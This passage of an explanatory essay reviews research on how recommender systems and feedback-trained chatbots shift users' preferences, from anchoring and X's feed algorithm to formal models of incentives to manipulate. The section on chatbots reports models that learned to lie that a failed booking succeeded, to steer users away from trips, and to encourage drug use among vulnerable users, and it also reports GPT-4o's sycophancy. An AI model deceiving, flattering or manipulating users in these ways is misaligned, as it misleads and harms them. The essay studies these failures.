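This pull makes a recommender look more accurate than it is. Let *u* be the rating a person would give without seeing a number, *p* the prediction on the screen, and *k* the strength of the pull. If the reported rating *r* lies part of the way from *u* to *p*, then

*r* = (1 − *k*)*u* + *kp*, and so *r* − *p* = (1 − *k*)(*u* − *p*).

If *k* is 0.35, as for the jokes, a prediction that is wrong by a full star appears to be wrong by only 0.65 stars. A company could mistake the smaller error for better modelling. In this simple case, anchoring slows the correction of the error but doesn't prevent it. If the system uses the reported rating as its prediction for the next item that the user likes equally well, that prediction will be wrong by 0.35 stars, and the one after it by about 0.12.

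*Online ratings systems shouldn't just be a numbers game* (Emory Business, 2020) describes follow-up work in which graphic displays biased people less than numbers did. The bias was stronger when people gave their rating on the same kind of display they had just seen.

*Effects of Online Recommendations on Consumers' Willingness to Pay* reports three experiments in which people priced digital songs after seeing recommendations. Both randomly assigned recommendations and real predictions that the researchers had distorted changed what people would pay, which is harder to dismiss as agreeableness than a change on a rating scale. Each extra star raised the price by 10–15%, according to *Shawn Curley*, a university profile from the Carlson School of Management. The effect remained when everyone had to listen to a sample of the song before naming a price. Some people may still have treated the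 stars as information, since nobody can tell from one hearing whether they will tire of a song.

### Seeing a film and being told it is good

In the sitcom experiment, everyone watched the same episode, so the number could not affect what they chose. Aridor, Kluver and colleagues (2022), in *The Economics of Recommender Systems*, studied choice on MovieLens, which does not stream films or earn money from them. For each user, they ranked the 750 unwatched films with the highest predicted ratings, then randomly assigned one film from each successive trio to each of three groups. Films in the control group appeared in neither a survey nor the "top picks" on the site's home page. Films in the exposure group could appear in the survey, which showed a title and poster and asked how much the user expected to like the film and how sure they were. Films in the recommendation group could appear both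 in the survey and among the "top picks", where they were shown with a predicted rating.

Because the films in a trio had nearly equal predicted ratings, differences in viewing should come from the treatment. The main analysis covered 1,006 users over six months. MovieLens has no direct record of what people watch, so the researchers used two measures of viewing. The strict measure counts a film only if the user had earlier marked it as unwatched or gave a viewing date within the study. The loose measure counts any new rating. The table covers trios in which the user saw at least one of the films.

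| Group of films | Watched, strict measure | Watched, loose measure |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 1.2% | 1.2% |
| Exposure only | 1.4% | 2.3% |
| Recommendation | 3.2% | 3.6% |

Recommending a film clearly made people more likely to watch it. Exposure accounts for a tenth of the increase on the strict measure and nearly half on the loose one. The strict measure is the better guide because the survey probably prompted some people to rate films they had seen years before, which would inflate the loose figure.

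Aridor and colleagues attribute the rest mainly to information. The chance that a user opened a film's details page was 1.2% in the control group and 4.5 percentage points higher for recommended films. Appearing in the survey made no difference. But the comparison doesn't hold visibility fixed, because a recommended film could appear on the home page as well as in the survey, and users could click on it there. A cleaner test would show two films equally often in the same place and give only one a predicted rating.

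The survey answers offer a more direct test, and they provide weaker evidence that recommendations work by informing users. On average, a recommendation did not make users significantly surer about a film or bring their expected rating closer to the site's prediction. It did have small effects on the least certain users, whose uncertainty fell by about 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1 and whose expected ratings moved about 0.06 rating points closer to the site's prediction. Based on Aridor and colleagues' estimates of how strongly expectations and uncertainty correlate with viewing, belief changes of this size would raise viewing by only about 0.1 percentage points, while the recommendation raised it by 1.8 points more than exposure did.

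The survey misses part of the effect, because the researchers could ask for a second opinion only about films the user still hadn't watched. If a recommendation convinced someone to watch a film that evening, the survey didn't record the change in belief. So information probably explains more than 0.1 points, but we can't tell from the experiment how much more.

None of this requires a change in taste. A user who learns that a film is a slow family drama may want to see it because they have always liked slow family dramas.

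### Switching X's algorithm on and off

To find a lasting change, researchers have to follow people for longer. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment from the summer of 2023. At the time, X let users choose between a chronological feed, which shows recent posts from accounts they follow, and an algorithmic one, which reorders those posts and adds others. The researchers randomly assigned American users to one of the feeds and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. The final survey was completed by 4,965 people. Before the experiment, 76% had been using the algorithmic feed and 24% the chronological one, so the assignment switched the algorithm on for some people and off for others.

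Switching it on moved political opinions in a conservative direction. Compared with people who stayed on the chronological feed, those who switched were:

- 4.7 percentage points more likely to give priority to issues that Republicans stress, such as immigration and crime
- 5.5 points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable
- 7.4 points less likely to view Ukraine's president positively

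An index of all the policy and news questions moved by 0.12 standard deviations. The algorithm did not change which party people identified with or how much they disliked the other side.

Switching the algorithm off moved the same index by only about 0.02 standard deviations, well within the range of chance. This group had about 3,800 people, three times as many as the other, so a reversal as large as the original shift would almost certainly have been detectable.

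Gauthier and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to the accounts people follow. X's algorithm showed more posts from political activists than the chronological feed did (27% against 22%) and far fewer from news organisations (11% against 27%). People who switched it on became more likely to follow conservative accounts, with 11.7% following at least one, compared with 8.0% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. People keep following these accounts after they switch the algorithm off. For example, if a user who follows 50 accounts adds ten activists the algorithm suggested and then returns to the chronological feed, it will show posts from all 60.

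The researchers tested this by checking what a chronological feed would contain for each group at the end of the experiment. For people who had switched the algorithm on, the share of posts from conservative accounts was 9 percentage points higher. That figure comes from the minority who installed a browser extension, so its exact size is uncertain.

This mechanism may also explain an earlier result that seems to conflict with it. During the 2020 American election, academics working with Meta replaced the algorithmic feeds of some Facebook and Instagram users with chronological ones. The content changed a good deal and people used the platforms less, but the researchers found no detectable effect on polarisation or political attitudes. The experiment tested only switching the algorithm off, among people who had already used it and had kept the accounts they followed. Both results can hold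 if an algorithm has its main effect when a person first uses it, so the experiment may not show, as many people concluded, that feed algorithms have little political influence. Gauthier and colleagues note that studies in which people left Facebook altogether did find some political effects, which fits this explanation because leaving also removes the posts from followed accounts.

Other differences between the studies could also explain why their results differ. X in 2023 had a different owner, users and algorithm from Facebook in 2020. The people on X's chronological feed had also actively chosen it, and they may react differently to an algorithm than other users would. Adjusting for age, education and similar traits did not remove the asymmetry, but Gauthier and colleagues acknowledge that a trait such as a desire for control could still contribute. Randomly assigning new users to a feed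 on the day they join would avoid this self-selection.

The experiment also does not show that the new opinions last, because participants answered the final survey while still using their assigned feeds. To measure persistence directly, the researchers would have had to switch the algorithm off again for the people who had tried it and survey them some weeks later. Even if the opinions lasted, the cause might be the accounts participants followed rather than a settled change of mind. Removing those accounts for a random half of the group would help distinguish the two explanations. The difference matters to designers because a platform can offer users a way to review or reset the list of accounts they follow, but not their convictions.

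### The reminder to go to bed

Besides a follow list, which the user can see and edit, a recommender keeps a statistical profile of each user. A short-video platform in China accidentally changed users' profiles through a campaign in the spring of 2022 that was meant to reduce late-night viewing. Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026) analyse the campaign in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*. Twenty-eight celebrities recorded clips of under 30 seconds, kindly telling viewers that it was late and time to sleep. For a random 10% of users, the platform raised the clips' ranking scores between 1 and 5 a.m., stopping once a user had received one.

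Luo and colleagues compared 100,000 users from the treated group with 100,000 others. During the campaign, 18.5% of the treated users received a clip, against 2.3% of the rest. Late-night use was 14.75% higher in the treated group, and total use 2.18% higher. The boost ended after about a week, but late-night use was still 3.6% higher eight weeks later.

Most treated users never received a clip, so the effect on those who did must have been much larger. Luo and colleagues estimate it at 93%. That percentage is relative to average late-night use across all users, including the third who never opened the app at those hours, so the percentage increase over late-night viewers' normal use was smaller. The response is still surprisingly strong for one clip in a feed of about 400 videos a day.

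Their explanation is that the clip acted as an experiment for the recommender:

1. The system had underestimated some users' interest in celebrity entertainment, so it rarely showed them any and received little evidence that it was wrong.
2. The campaign put a celebrity in front of these users.
3. Their reactions gave the system new data about what they would watch.
4. The system updated its picture of them and went on showing different videos after the campaign had ended.

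Several results fit this account. In the eight weeks after the campaign, treated users' feeds contained relatively more games and anime and fewer videos about books and cars. The categories that gained most were generally those popular with people who watched celebrity content. Viewing of live broadcasts, which are not part of the short-video recommender, did not increase. If the celebrities had simply made people fonder of the app, live viewing would probably have risen too.

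However, the mix of categories in the feed changed very little. Games rose from 3.92% of recommended videos to about 4.07%, and across all categories only about 0.4 of every 100 videos moved from one category to another during the campaign. A shift that small seems unlikely to raise late-night viewing by 15% on its own, so if the explanation is right, the system must also have chosen better videos within categories. Users did watch a larger share of what it recommended in almost every category. Luo and colleagues also expected users who had previously seen a moderate amount of celebrity content to respond most strongly. The estimates fit that prediction, but the differences between groups were too small to distinguish from chance.

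Luo and colleagues do not fully rule out that the clips worked as advertising and made people keener on the platform's videos in general. The extra late-night viewing might also have caused the shift towards games and anime, rather than the other way round, because the system ranks videos partly by time of day.

An experiment could separate the system's learning from the users' reactions by running two copies of the recommender after the campaign, one trained with data from the campaign week and one without it. The platform would assign users to the copies at random, so any difference between the two groups would come from that data alone. In the actual experiment, treated and untreated users shared one model, so what it learned from the treated group may also have affected recommendations to the untreated group, which would make the measured effect too small.

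If the system did learn, it may have discovered a taste that users already had and were glad to see served. Or it may have learned what keeps a tired person scrolling late at night, and encouraged a habit that the person would disown the next day. Luo and colleagues mostly describe the change as better matching, though they say that its effect on users' welfare is an open question. Longer viewing is consistent with either explanation, as in the model by Kleinberg and colleagues, and so is a higher share of videos watched.

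The timing of the increase slightly favours the habit reading. After six weeks, late-night use was still detectably higher, but total use was not. A feed that suited people better should have attracted them in the afternoon too. This is weak evidence, since an increase confined to four hours of the night may be too small to detect in a daily total.

Both readings can also be true of the same person, who may enjoy gaming videos and still wish they had gone to sleep. To find out, the platform could ask people the next day whether they were glad they had stayed up, or offer them a lock that closes the app at 1 a.m. If the people whose viewing had risen most were also the most eager to accept the lock, that would strongly support the habit reading. The platform's own view that late-night viewing is unhealthy is not evidence that its users agree.

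### Are recommenders making people predictable?

In *Human Compatible*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell makes the much stronger claim that the way to get the most clicks is to "change the user's preferences so that they become more predictable". He argues that social media algorithms have learned to do this, pushing people towards extreme views because extremists click more reliably. Freitas-Groff, in *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing users' preferences?*, accepts that a sufficiently sophisticated system could behave this way but doubts that current ones do. Making a person more predictable is hard, and a system can gain far more by finding things the person already likes. Introducing someone to a new video channel also makes their next click easier to guess, without changing their tastes.

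Russell's claim is true only if recommenders change what people want, the changes make people easier to predict, and the systems choose what to show because it has this effect. The evidence for each part is quite different.

The experiment on X supports the idea that a recommender can change opinions. But Gauthier and colleagues did not measure whether the people who changed had become more predictable, and they found no effect on partisanship or hostility between parties, where a push towards extremes would be most likely to appear. Posts in the algorithmic feed also had nearly five times as many likes as those in the chronological feed, so the system may simply have promoted popular posts and changed opinions as a by-product.

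Anchoring makes people's ratings more predictable because it moves them towards the displayed prediction, whatever people think of the film. According to the University of Michigan slides, people in the study by Cosley and colleagues also repeated their old ratings more consistently when the site displayed an accurate prediction. These effects concern what people report, and the experiments did not test whether people's tastes changed afterwards.

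The sleep-reminder experiment shows why rising accuracy is hard to interpret. The recommender apparently became better at choosing videos that people would watch, but this may be because it learned more about them, not because they became easier to predict. A platform could distinguish these explanations by keeping an old copy of its model. Suppose the old copy predicted 60% of a group's choices in January, and the updated model predicts 70% in June. If the old copy still predicts only 60% in June, the improvement probably came from the update. If the old copy now also predicts 70%, the people have become easier to predict. The platform would also need a comparison group with no recommendations, because people's habits may settle as they get older or busier.

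Most of the evidence that people's choices narrow over the long run comes from simulations, though some studies of real platforms also report less varied listening. In *The Diversity Paradox Revisited*, Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2026) used real purchase records from Amazon and listening records from Last.fm, a music service, to simulate what the users would do next. At each step, a simulated user picks a recommended item with a fixed probability, called the adoption rate, and otherwise chooses independently. The recommender retrains on these choices at regular intervals.

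At the end of the simulation, users who followed recommendations more often could have more varied consumption than those who followed them less. But at any fixed rate of following recommendations, each user's consumption became less varied over time, with every type of recommender tested. Comparing users at a single point in time can therefore suggest that recommendations broaden people's choices while those choices are narrowing.

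It is less clear that the recommender causes the narrowing. Barlacchi and colleagues report that the adoption rate mostly affects how varied consumption is at the start, and has little effect on how it changes afterwards. If recommendations were the main cause, people who followed them more often should narrow faster. The simulation's assumptions about how users choose on their own may cause part of the decline. When simulated users choose for themselves, 40% of the items they consider come from their own past favourites and another 40% from the most popular items overall, so they are likely to repeat themselves even without recommendations. A drop in the variety of what people buy also does not necessarily mean that their wants have narrowed.

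The simulation does show that narrowing can happen without any intention or incentive to cause it. The simulated recommenders only rank items by how relevant they seem and cannot plan to change anyone. Evidence of narrowing on a real platform would therefore not establish that its system had learned to make users predictable. Researchers would also need to show that the system chooses items partly for their effect on the user's later behaviour, for example by passing over a video the user would enjoy now in favour of one that makes future clicks more certain. None of the field experiments described here tested for this. Even simpler properties, such as whether a system makes preferences difficult to change, are hard to measure from outside a company, as *Trends in the Coerciveness of Amazon Book Recommendations* points out. Whether training would reward a system for shifting its users depends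 on what the system maximises and over how long a period. Researchers have so far studied this mostly with formal models.

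## Keeping a system from gaining by changing its user

Suppose a booking site trains software to maximise the total of a traveller's ratings over many stays. The traveller loves small hotels, but the site lists few good ones, so those stays earn about 6 out of 10. It lists plenty of good chain hotels, which people who like chains rate 9. Suppose this traveller would rate the first three chain stays 3 each, then come to like chains and rate them 9 too. Over *n* stays, serving the traveller's existing taste earns 6*n* points, while changing it earns 9*n* − 18. The totals are equal after six stays, and after twenty, changing the taste leads by 162 to 120.

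Software can change its users' tastes without anyone at the site intending it. Training tries out variations in what the software recommends and keeps those that raise the total of users' ratings, regardless of why the ratings rose. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, suggest two reasons why some tastes might lead to higher ratings than others. A platform may have more content for them, and people with strong preferences may engage more than people with mild ones.

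### A taste that follows the recommendations

Dean and Morgenstern (2022), in *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations*, describe a user's preferences as an arrow *p* of length one, with a coordinate for each feature an item can have. Each item is an arrow *q* of the same length. The match between them, *p* · *q*, is what you get by multiplying the coordinates in pairs and adding up. It runs from −1 to 1 and stands for the user's rating. After the user consumes the item, the new preference is

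*p* + η(*p* · *q*)*q*, rescaled to length one,

where η sets how strongly one item moves the user. Items the user likes pull the preference towards them, and items the user dislikes push it away.

Suppose a user has tastes *p* = (0.6, 0.8), where the first number is for comedy and the second for drama, and the system recommends a pure comedy, *q* = (1, 0). The match is 0.6. If η is 0.5, the film adds 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 to the first coordinate, giving (0.9, 0.8), which rescales to about (0.75, 0.66). A second comedy will therefore score 0.75, although the system has learned nothing about the user. After five comedies the match is 0.98, but it is still 0.6 when measured against the user's original tastes.

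This makes high ratings almost trivial to achieve, as Dean and Morgenstern point out. Any item the user likes even slightly will do, as long as the system keeps recommending it. In the example, recommending a thousand comedies would score more than 999 of the 1,000 possible points. An item that fitted the user perfectly would score 1 from the start, so the system doesn't gain by changing the tastes of someone it could already please completely. But it loses almost nothing by misunderstanding them. If the system gives every user the nearest item in the catalogue, people with somewhat different tastes end up with identical tastes, which Dean and Morgenstern call mode collapse.

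The update rule is an assumption borrowed from models of political polarisation. It leaves out boredom, which would have the opposite effect. The field experiments on recommendations do not provide a value for η.

### What a short horizon leaves in place

The hotel software would gain nothing by changing the traveller if training rewarded it only for the next stay, because a small hotel earns 6 and a chain earns 3. Researchers call such software myopic, and it is harder to build than it sounds.

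Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, distinguish between the existence of an incentive and its discovery. An incentive exists if some behaviour would raise the score, but it stays hidden if the training procedure never connects the behaviour with the gain. One of their tests is a game in which cooperating lowers the current round's score by half a point and raises the next round's by a full point. A learner rewarded only for the current round should never cooperate, and ordinary learners almost never did.

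The researchers then added population-based training, a tuning method that runs many learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Each learner was still myopic, but those that happened to cooperate collected the delayed points, scored better and were copied more often. As a result, large populations often ended up cooperating. Another standard algorithm also failed, by learning to cooperate, in three of five runs without this tuning. In its records, cooperating tended to coincide with the bonus for having cooperated just before, which made cooperation look better than it was.

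They also simulated a news site where seeing an article made readers more interested in its topic and affected how often they came back. Population-based training made the recommender accurate sooner, but it also changed readers' interests faster and further. The extra change appeared only in learners with an accuracy above 60%, so a test on a weak system could miss it.

A company could set up the same kind of selection by accident if it trained only myopic recommenders but kept whichever version had the best quarterly figures. This would favour anything that raised those figures, including changes in the company's users. Krueger and colleagues tried to block this by rotating learners through copies of the environment, so that when a learner changes one copy, the next learner there gets the benefit. The rotation mostly worked in the simple tests but not on the simulated news site.

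A short horizon can also reward influence that a longer one would discourage. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of clickbait, which wins a click today but loses the platform its users' trust later. Software that counts only today's click will choose clickbait every time. YouTube explored longer horizons partly for this reason. But a longer horizon also gives software time to influence users more slowly and collect the rewards. For a simple case with one irreversible change of preference, the paper proves that if the changed user would yield a higher average reward, changing the user becomes optimal once the horizon is long enough.

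Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, models an AI adviser that earns approval in each round and whose messages can make the person rely on it more. In a worked example, the adviser's best strategy never builds reliance in sessions of 15 rounds but does in sessions of 16, so a developer who tested only the shorter sessions would see nothing wrong. The model covers how much advice a person follows, and Oberman leaves changes in what the person wants to future work.

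### Charging the system for the change

A designer can instead include the change in a user's preferences in the score. This requires a baseline, because people's tastes also change without software. In the 2022 paper, Carroll and colleagues say the ideal baseline would be the preferences a person would develop if they could see and take in everything on offer. Nobody can do that, so they use the preferences people develop when a recommender picks items at random, and call the resulting changes natural preference shifts.

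To forecast what a new recommender would do to people before anyone uses it, they follow these steps:

1. Train a neural network on past sessions to infer a user's current preferences from what the system showed and what the user chose. This uses the logistic choice rule to connect preferences with choices.
2. Take a user's history and add the items that the new recommender would show next.
3. Draw a likely choice, add it to the history, and repeat.

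Running the same steps with the random recommender gives the natural course of the user's preferences. They then train a system on the sum of three scores. The first measures how well the chosen items suit the user's preferences at the time, the second uses the user's initial preferences instead, and the third uses the natural ones.

They tested this on simulated users whose tastes were directions on a circle. Users chose more predictably when their tastes lay in either of two regions of the circle, so a system could gain more from serving them there. The table gives each system's total over a session when the system could train directly on these users.

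| Preferences used to judge the items | Myopic | Long horizon | Myopic, penalised | Long horizon, penalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Those held at the time | 5.71 | 7.49 | 6.20 | 5.28 |
| Initial | 1.99 | −0.08 | 3.61 | 6.21 |
| Natural | 2.01 | −1.09 | 3.10 | 4.57 |

The long-horizon system without a penalty had the highest engagement, but its recommendations had no value when judged by users' initial tastes. Adding the penalty largely fixed this. Carroll and colleagues describe the loss of engagement as slight, but it fell from 7.49 to 5.28, a drop of about 30% that few companies would accept willingly. Two of the obvious remedies, the penalty and a short horizon, also don't combine well. The penalty worked better with a long horizon, presumably because a short-horizon system cannot plan around a shift that builds up over several steps.

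A real designer would have to rely on the forecasts, since nobody can look up a user's true preferences. When the unpenalised long-horizon system trained on forecast users, its combined score was 7.17 according to the forecasts, but its true score was 3.36. The forecasts still ranked the penalised system higher, so they are good enough for comparing two recommenders, but an error that large means they can't certify that one is harmless.

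The baseline is also open to dispute. If most of a platform's videos are celebrity gossip, a random feed is mostly gossip, and it seems doubtful that its effects should count as natural. In the simulation, the random feed also shifted users' preferences, in the opposite direction from the other recommenders. The penalty applies equally to a shift the user would welcome, such as learning to enjoy opera.

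Dean and Morgenstern aim to keep preferences still by mixing items at random. If the catalogue contains items at (0.96, 0.28) and (0, 1), both match the earlier user at (0.6, 0.8) with a score of 0.8. One pulls the user towards comedy and the other towards drama, so if the system shows each half the time, the pulls cancel on average. Both items must be fairly close to the user's taste. In this two-feature case, each must match at better than about 0.71, or a chance step to one side tends to grow.

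The proof assumes that people become less sensitive to recommendations over time, and that the catalogue has suitable items on different sides of each user's taste. The system also needs the user's initial preferences, which it usually has to infer from reactions to items that are already changing those preferences. The commercial difficulty may be worse, because the mixture scores about 0.8 indefinitely, while a system that repeats either item will soon score nearly 1. A company that compares the two by their ratings will therefore pick the one that changes its users.

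### Which version of the user should judge

Penalties and random mixes both give special weight to the preferences a person starts with, or would have had anyway. Carroll and colleagues (2024) ask whether any rule for choosing among a person's past, present and possible preferences would be safe to maximise.

The main example is Bob, who does not want to see conspiracy theories. If the system shows him some, he becomes a conspiracy theorist and wants more. Scored by his preferences at the time, the first exposure is worth −100 and each later one +100. If doing nothing scores zero, influencing Bob breaks even after two rounds and is 100 points ahead after three. No policy is best by both his original and his later preferences, because the original Bob would not want even his later self to be shown conspiracy theories, while the converted Bob would object to being left alone.

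Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives:

| Objective | Whose preferences count | How it goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The user's at each moment | It rewards making the user easier to please |
| Final reward | The user's at the end | The user's earlier objections count for nothing |
| Initial reward | The user's at the start | It can lock the user in and ignore a real change of mind |
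| Natural shifts reward | Those the user would have had without the system | It can't credit improvements on that course, and may still reward influence |
| Constrained real-time reward | The user's at each moment, provided that the system doesn't alter their course | It often permits only inaction |
| Myopic reward | The user's now, for the next step only | It still permits clickbait, and the system is less capable |
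| Privileged reward | One set that the designer considers correct | Someone has to pick the set, and the system may push the user away from it |
| Unambiguous improvement | Every set the user could come to have | It often permits only inaction |

Several of these objectives resemble existing practice. Recommenders trained for long-run engagement roughly maximise real-time reward. Standard chatbot training is closer to maximising final reward, because people rate an answer after reading it, when it may already have persuaded them.

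Initial reward judges a system only by the user's old preferences, but it can still lead the system to change what the user wants. This failure is the least obvious because such a system seems to have no reason to influence the new preferences. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, although he would hate the life once he had it. A system that maximises his initial preferences will push him into poetry, which changes what he wants, and then keep him there while he is miserable.

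The last objective in the table accepts a policy only if every version of the user would find it at least as good as having no system. Each of the other seven objectives can violate this condition in some setting. But the original Bob and the converted Bob agree on nothing, so the system must leave Bob alone. A language tutor or a therapist would also fail the condition if some version of the client preferred to stay as they were.

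Better mathematics probably won't remove the problem. Carroll and colleagues point out that the influence in Bob's case may look desirable if we keep all the numbers and change only the story. For example, the unwelcome item could be piano practice, which a child dislikes at first and later loves. Whether a shift is legitimate depends on what changed and how, and the formula includes neither. Carroll and colleagues remain cautiously optimistic, because people manage to help one another acceptably without having solved this problem.

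These results describe the best possible policy for a given objective. They don't show that ordinary training would find it.

### Chatbots trained on approval

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested what a language model learns from ordinary training on user feedback. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that its developer had already trained for safety. Simulated users gave its answers a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and the researchers retrained the model on that feedback and repeated the cycle.

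In one setting, the model tried to book a trip, but the booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users tended to react badly when told about the error. Within a few cycles, the model learned to say that the booking had succeeded, or to talk the user out of going, for example by raising doubts about the weather. The second tactic is a small preference shift, and it works because a user who no longer wants the trip has no reason to mind that the booking failed.

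In another setting, users described a temptation such as drug use. Most gave good ratings to sensible advice, but a minority approved when the model encouraged them to give in. Even when that minority was 2% of users, the model learned to recognise them from descriptions of their character and to encourage only them. It scored no differently from the original model on standard tests for toxicity and sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear).

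The obvious safeguards did not work reliably. Adding safety examples, up to 75% of the training data, barely changed the harmful behaviour but improved the model's test scores. Using a second model to remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped, but in the booking task it stopped the model from lying and not from steering people away from booking, which is harder to detect. When the model wrote out its reasoning, it almost always justified the harmful advice by appealing to the user's well-being, so its stated motives are of little use for detecting harmful behaviour.

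All of this happened in conversations of one or two exchanges, so a short horizon did not prevent it. Williams and colleagues also tried up to ten exchanges, but training was unstable and the behaviour got no worse. The users were simulated, and some were unrealistic by design. In one setting, for example, every user who tried something harmful for the first time enjoyed it. Most of the tactics the chatbots learned exploited wishes or blind spots that users already had, so the experiment is better evidence that training on approval can go wrong than that chatbots change what people want.

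The same applies to a well-known case with real users. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. The company had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward signal. It believes this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

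OpenAI had only weak warning signs before release. Its behaviour tests generally looked good, though none of its pre-release tests tracked sycophancy. A small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the users' response. By Sunday 27 April the problem was clear enough that OpenAI changed the model's instructions, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version. It has since promised to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release even when user tests look good.

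This is the company's own early diagnosis, and the company released several changes at once, so nobody can say how much the ratings contributed. The episode does show that real users can approve of a version that the company withdraws within days.

OpenAI's first statement, reproduced in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), blamed the sycophancy on too much focus on short-term feedback. That suggests rewarding what users think after a month instead of after a message. This would catch advice that people come to regret, as a longer horizon does with clickbait, but it would also reward anything that makes them more attached to the chatbot. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) examined the records of people who had long and frequent conversations with chatbots. After either side expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation lasted more than twice as long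 on average. This doesn't show that one causes the other, since people in the mood for a long conversation may also be readier for romance. But a chatbot rewarded for long conversations could still learn to use the pattern. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) argues for adapting models to individuals, but accepts that a system could gradually write its own objectives into its users' preferences, which it calls "preference laundering".

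### Letting users choose the algorithm

If designers can't agree on which influence to allow, a platform could offer several recommenders and let people pick. This protects people only if they can tell a recommender that serves them from one that doesn't.

Schleef (2026), in *Consumer Choice between Recommendation Algorithms*, tested this with 284 American participants who chose lotteries from ranked lists. One algorithm ranked the lotteries by the participant's attitude to risk, measured beforehand. The other also favoured lotteries that were cheap for the platform to provide. Participants made ten choices with each, knowing that the algorithms differed but not how.

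The lotteries people chose with the platform's algorithm paid $0.70 less on average, and people were $0.57 worse off per choice after allowing for their attitudes to risk. They did react to the algorithm, taking the top item 21% of the time, compared with 45% under the algorithm that served their interests.

Schleef then gave each participant a dollar to spend on influencing which algorithm they would get for ten more choices. The odds started at 50–50, and each percentage point cost two cents. On average, people paid $0.14 towards the better algorithm, enough to raise its chances to 57%. The amount each person paid was almost unrelated to how much they stood to gain. Schleef concludes that offering a choice of algorithms may not be enough to protect consumers.

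The pricing weakens that conclusion. Spending the whole dollar raised the chance of getting the better algorithm by 50 percentage points, so it was worthwhile only for someone who gained more than $2 from that algorithm, and by Schleef's calculation nobody gained that much. A participant who understood both algorithms perfectly would have paid nothing, whatever their gain. Good judgment would therefore partly explain why participants who gained more did not pay more. Letting participants choose between the algorithms for free would be a better test. The small positive average suggests that people have some sense of which algorithm serves them better, at least after trying both within about twenty minutes.

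The experiment also held people's preferences fixed, which makes the problem easier. Someone whose tastes a recommender has already changed may sincerely prefer that recommender, as the converted Bob would. Switching can also leave some of the influence in place, since people on X who turned the algorithm off kept following accounts it had led them to. Choosing an algorithm protects people best if they do it early, and a platform could help by saving their reasons for the choice and showing them those reasons a year later.

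Timing also limits the other remedies. In Oberman's model, a cap on how far advice can steer a person limits how much control they can lose, and a memory reset removes the incentive to build reliance if it comes soon enough. Neither reverses losses the steering has already caused. A reset can also harm the user, for example by erasing a travel agent's record that its client uses a wheelchair, so a designer would want to keep such facts while discarding the record of which messages won the client's approval.

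## Deciding which preferences to serve

Even when a booking agent doesn't steer its client, its designer may not know which of the client's wishes it should act on. Suppose the traveller to Washington writes "cheap" in every request. Late in the evening, when shown two tickets side by side, they usually pick the direct one over the cheaper one. In calmer moments they say they wish they would stop paying for convenience, because they are saving for a house. They also don't know that the cheap fare charges extra for suitcases, and learning this might change what they ask for, what they pick, or what they wish they would pick.

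Recommender research rarely explains how to settle such a conflict. Researchers usually justify recommender systems by saying that the systems estimate what users prefer and then recommend items that are good for them. Saying that the items are good for users is a claim about welfare, meaning how well a person's life goes. *Like It or Not* (Khosrowi and Beck, 2026) argues that the field has no coherent account of how choice, preference and welfare are connected, and that it relies on old economic theories that behavioural research and philosophy have since contradicted.

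A click is evidence of a benefit only if it reflects what the user prefers and satisfying that preference is good for the user. The survey of Twitter users gives reason to doubt the first condition, at least for political posts. Khosrowi and Beck go further and question whether recommender systems have real information about the preferences that matter for welfare. Their doubt seems well founded for a system that learns from watch time, but less so for one that asks people what they were glad to have seen.

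Philosophers relate preferences to welfare in two ways. Some hold that satisfying a person's preferences is what makes their life go well, a view Fumagalli (2025) defends in *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*. Others, including Daniel Hausman and Michael McPherson, treat preferences only as evidence of welfare, because people who seek their own benefit and judge it well tend to prefer what is good for them. An agent built on the evidence view can discount a preference when it has good evidence that the user misjudged something. If satisfying preferences is itself what makes a life go well, the agent has to know which preferences count.

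### Counting only the choices that agree

The simplest answer is to serve the preferences the user has now. Users know more about their own lives than the software does, and they have to live with the result. A company that must follow its users' wishes also has less room to pass off its own interests as theirs. But the traveller has no single current preference between the two tickets, because their choice depends on the time of day.

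Behavioural welfare economics tries to determine what is good for people whose choices are inconsistent in this way. In *Beyond Revealed Preference*, Bernheim and Rangel (2008) separate the options from "ancillary conditions", which are features of the situation that may affect a choice but shouldn't count towards welfare, such as the order of a list, a default or an irrelevant number. They rank one option above another only if the person never chooses the second when the first is available, whatever the ancillary conditions.

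Suppose there is also a poor flight, which costs more than the direct one and takes longer than the cheap one.

| Flights on offer | Morning choice | Evening choice |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap and poor | Cheap | Cheap |
| Direct and poor | Direct | Direct |
| Cheap and direct | Cheap | Direct |
| All three | Cheap | Direct |

The traveller never picks the poor flight, so the rule ranks both of the others above it. The rule doesn't rank the cheap flight against the direct one. An agent could use it to shorten the list but not to choose which ticket to buy.

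This caution has advantages. The rule never overrules a choice, since anything the person would pick under some condition remains acceptable. Bernheim and Rangel prove that every other rule with this property gives fewer definite answers. They also prove that the rule's rankings are never circular, so nobody could use them to draw an agent into losing trades like those Lichtenstein offered the student with the contradictory bets.

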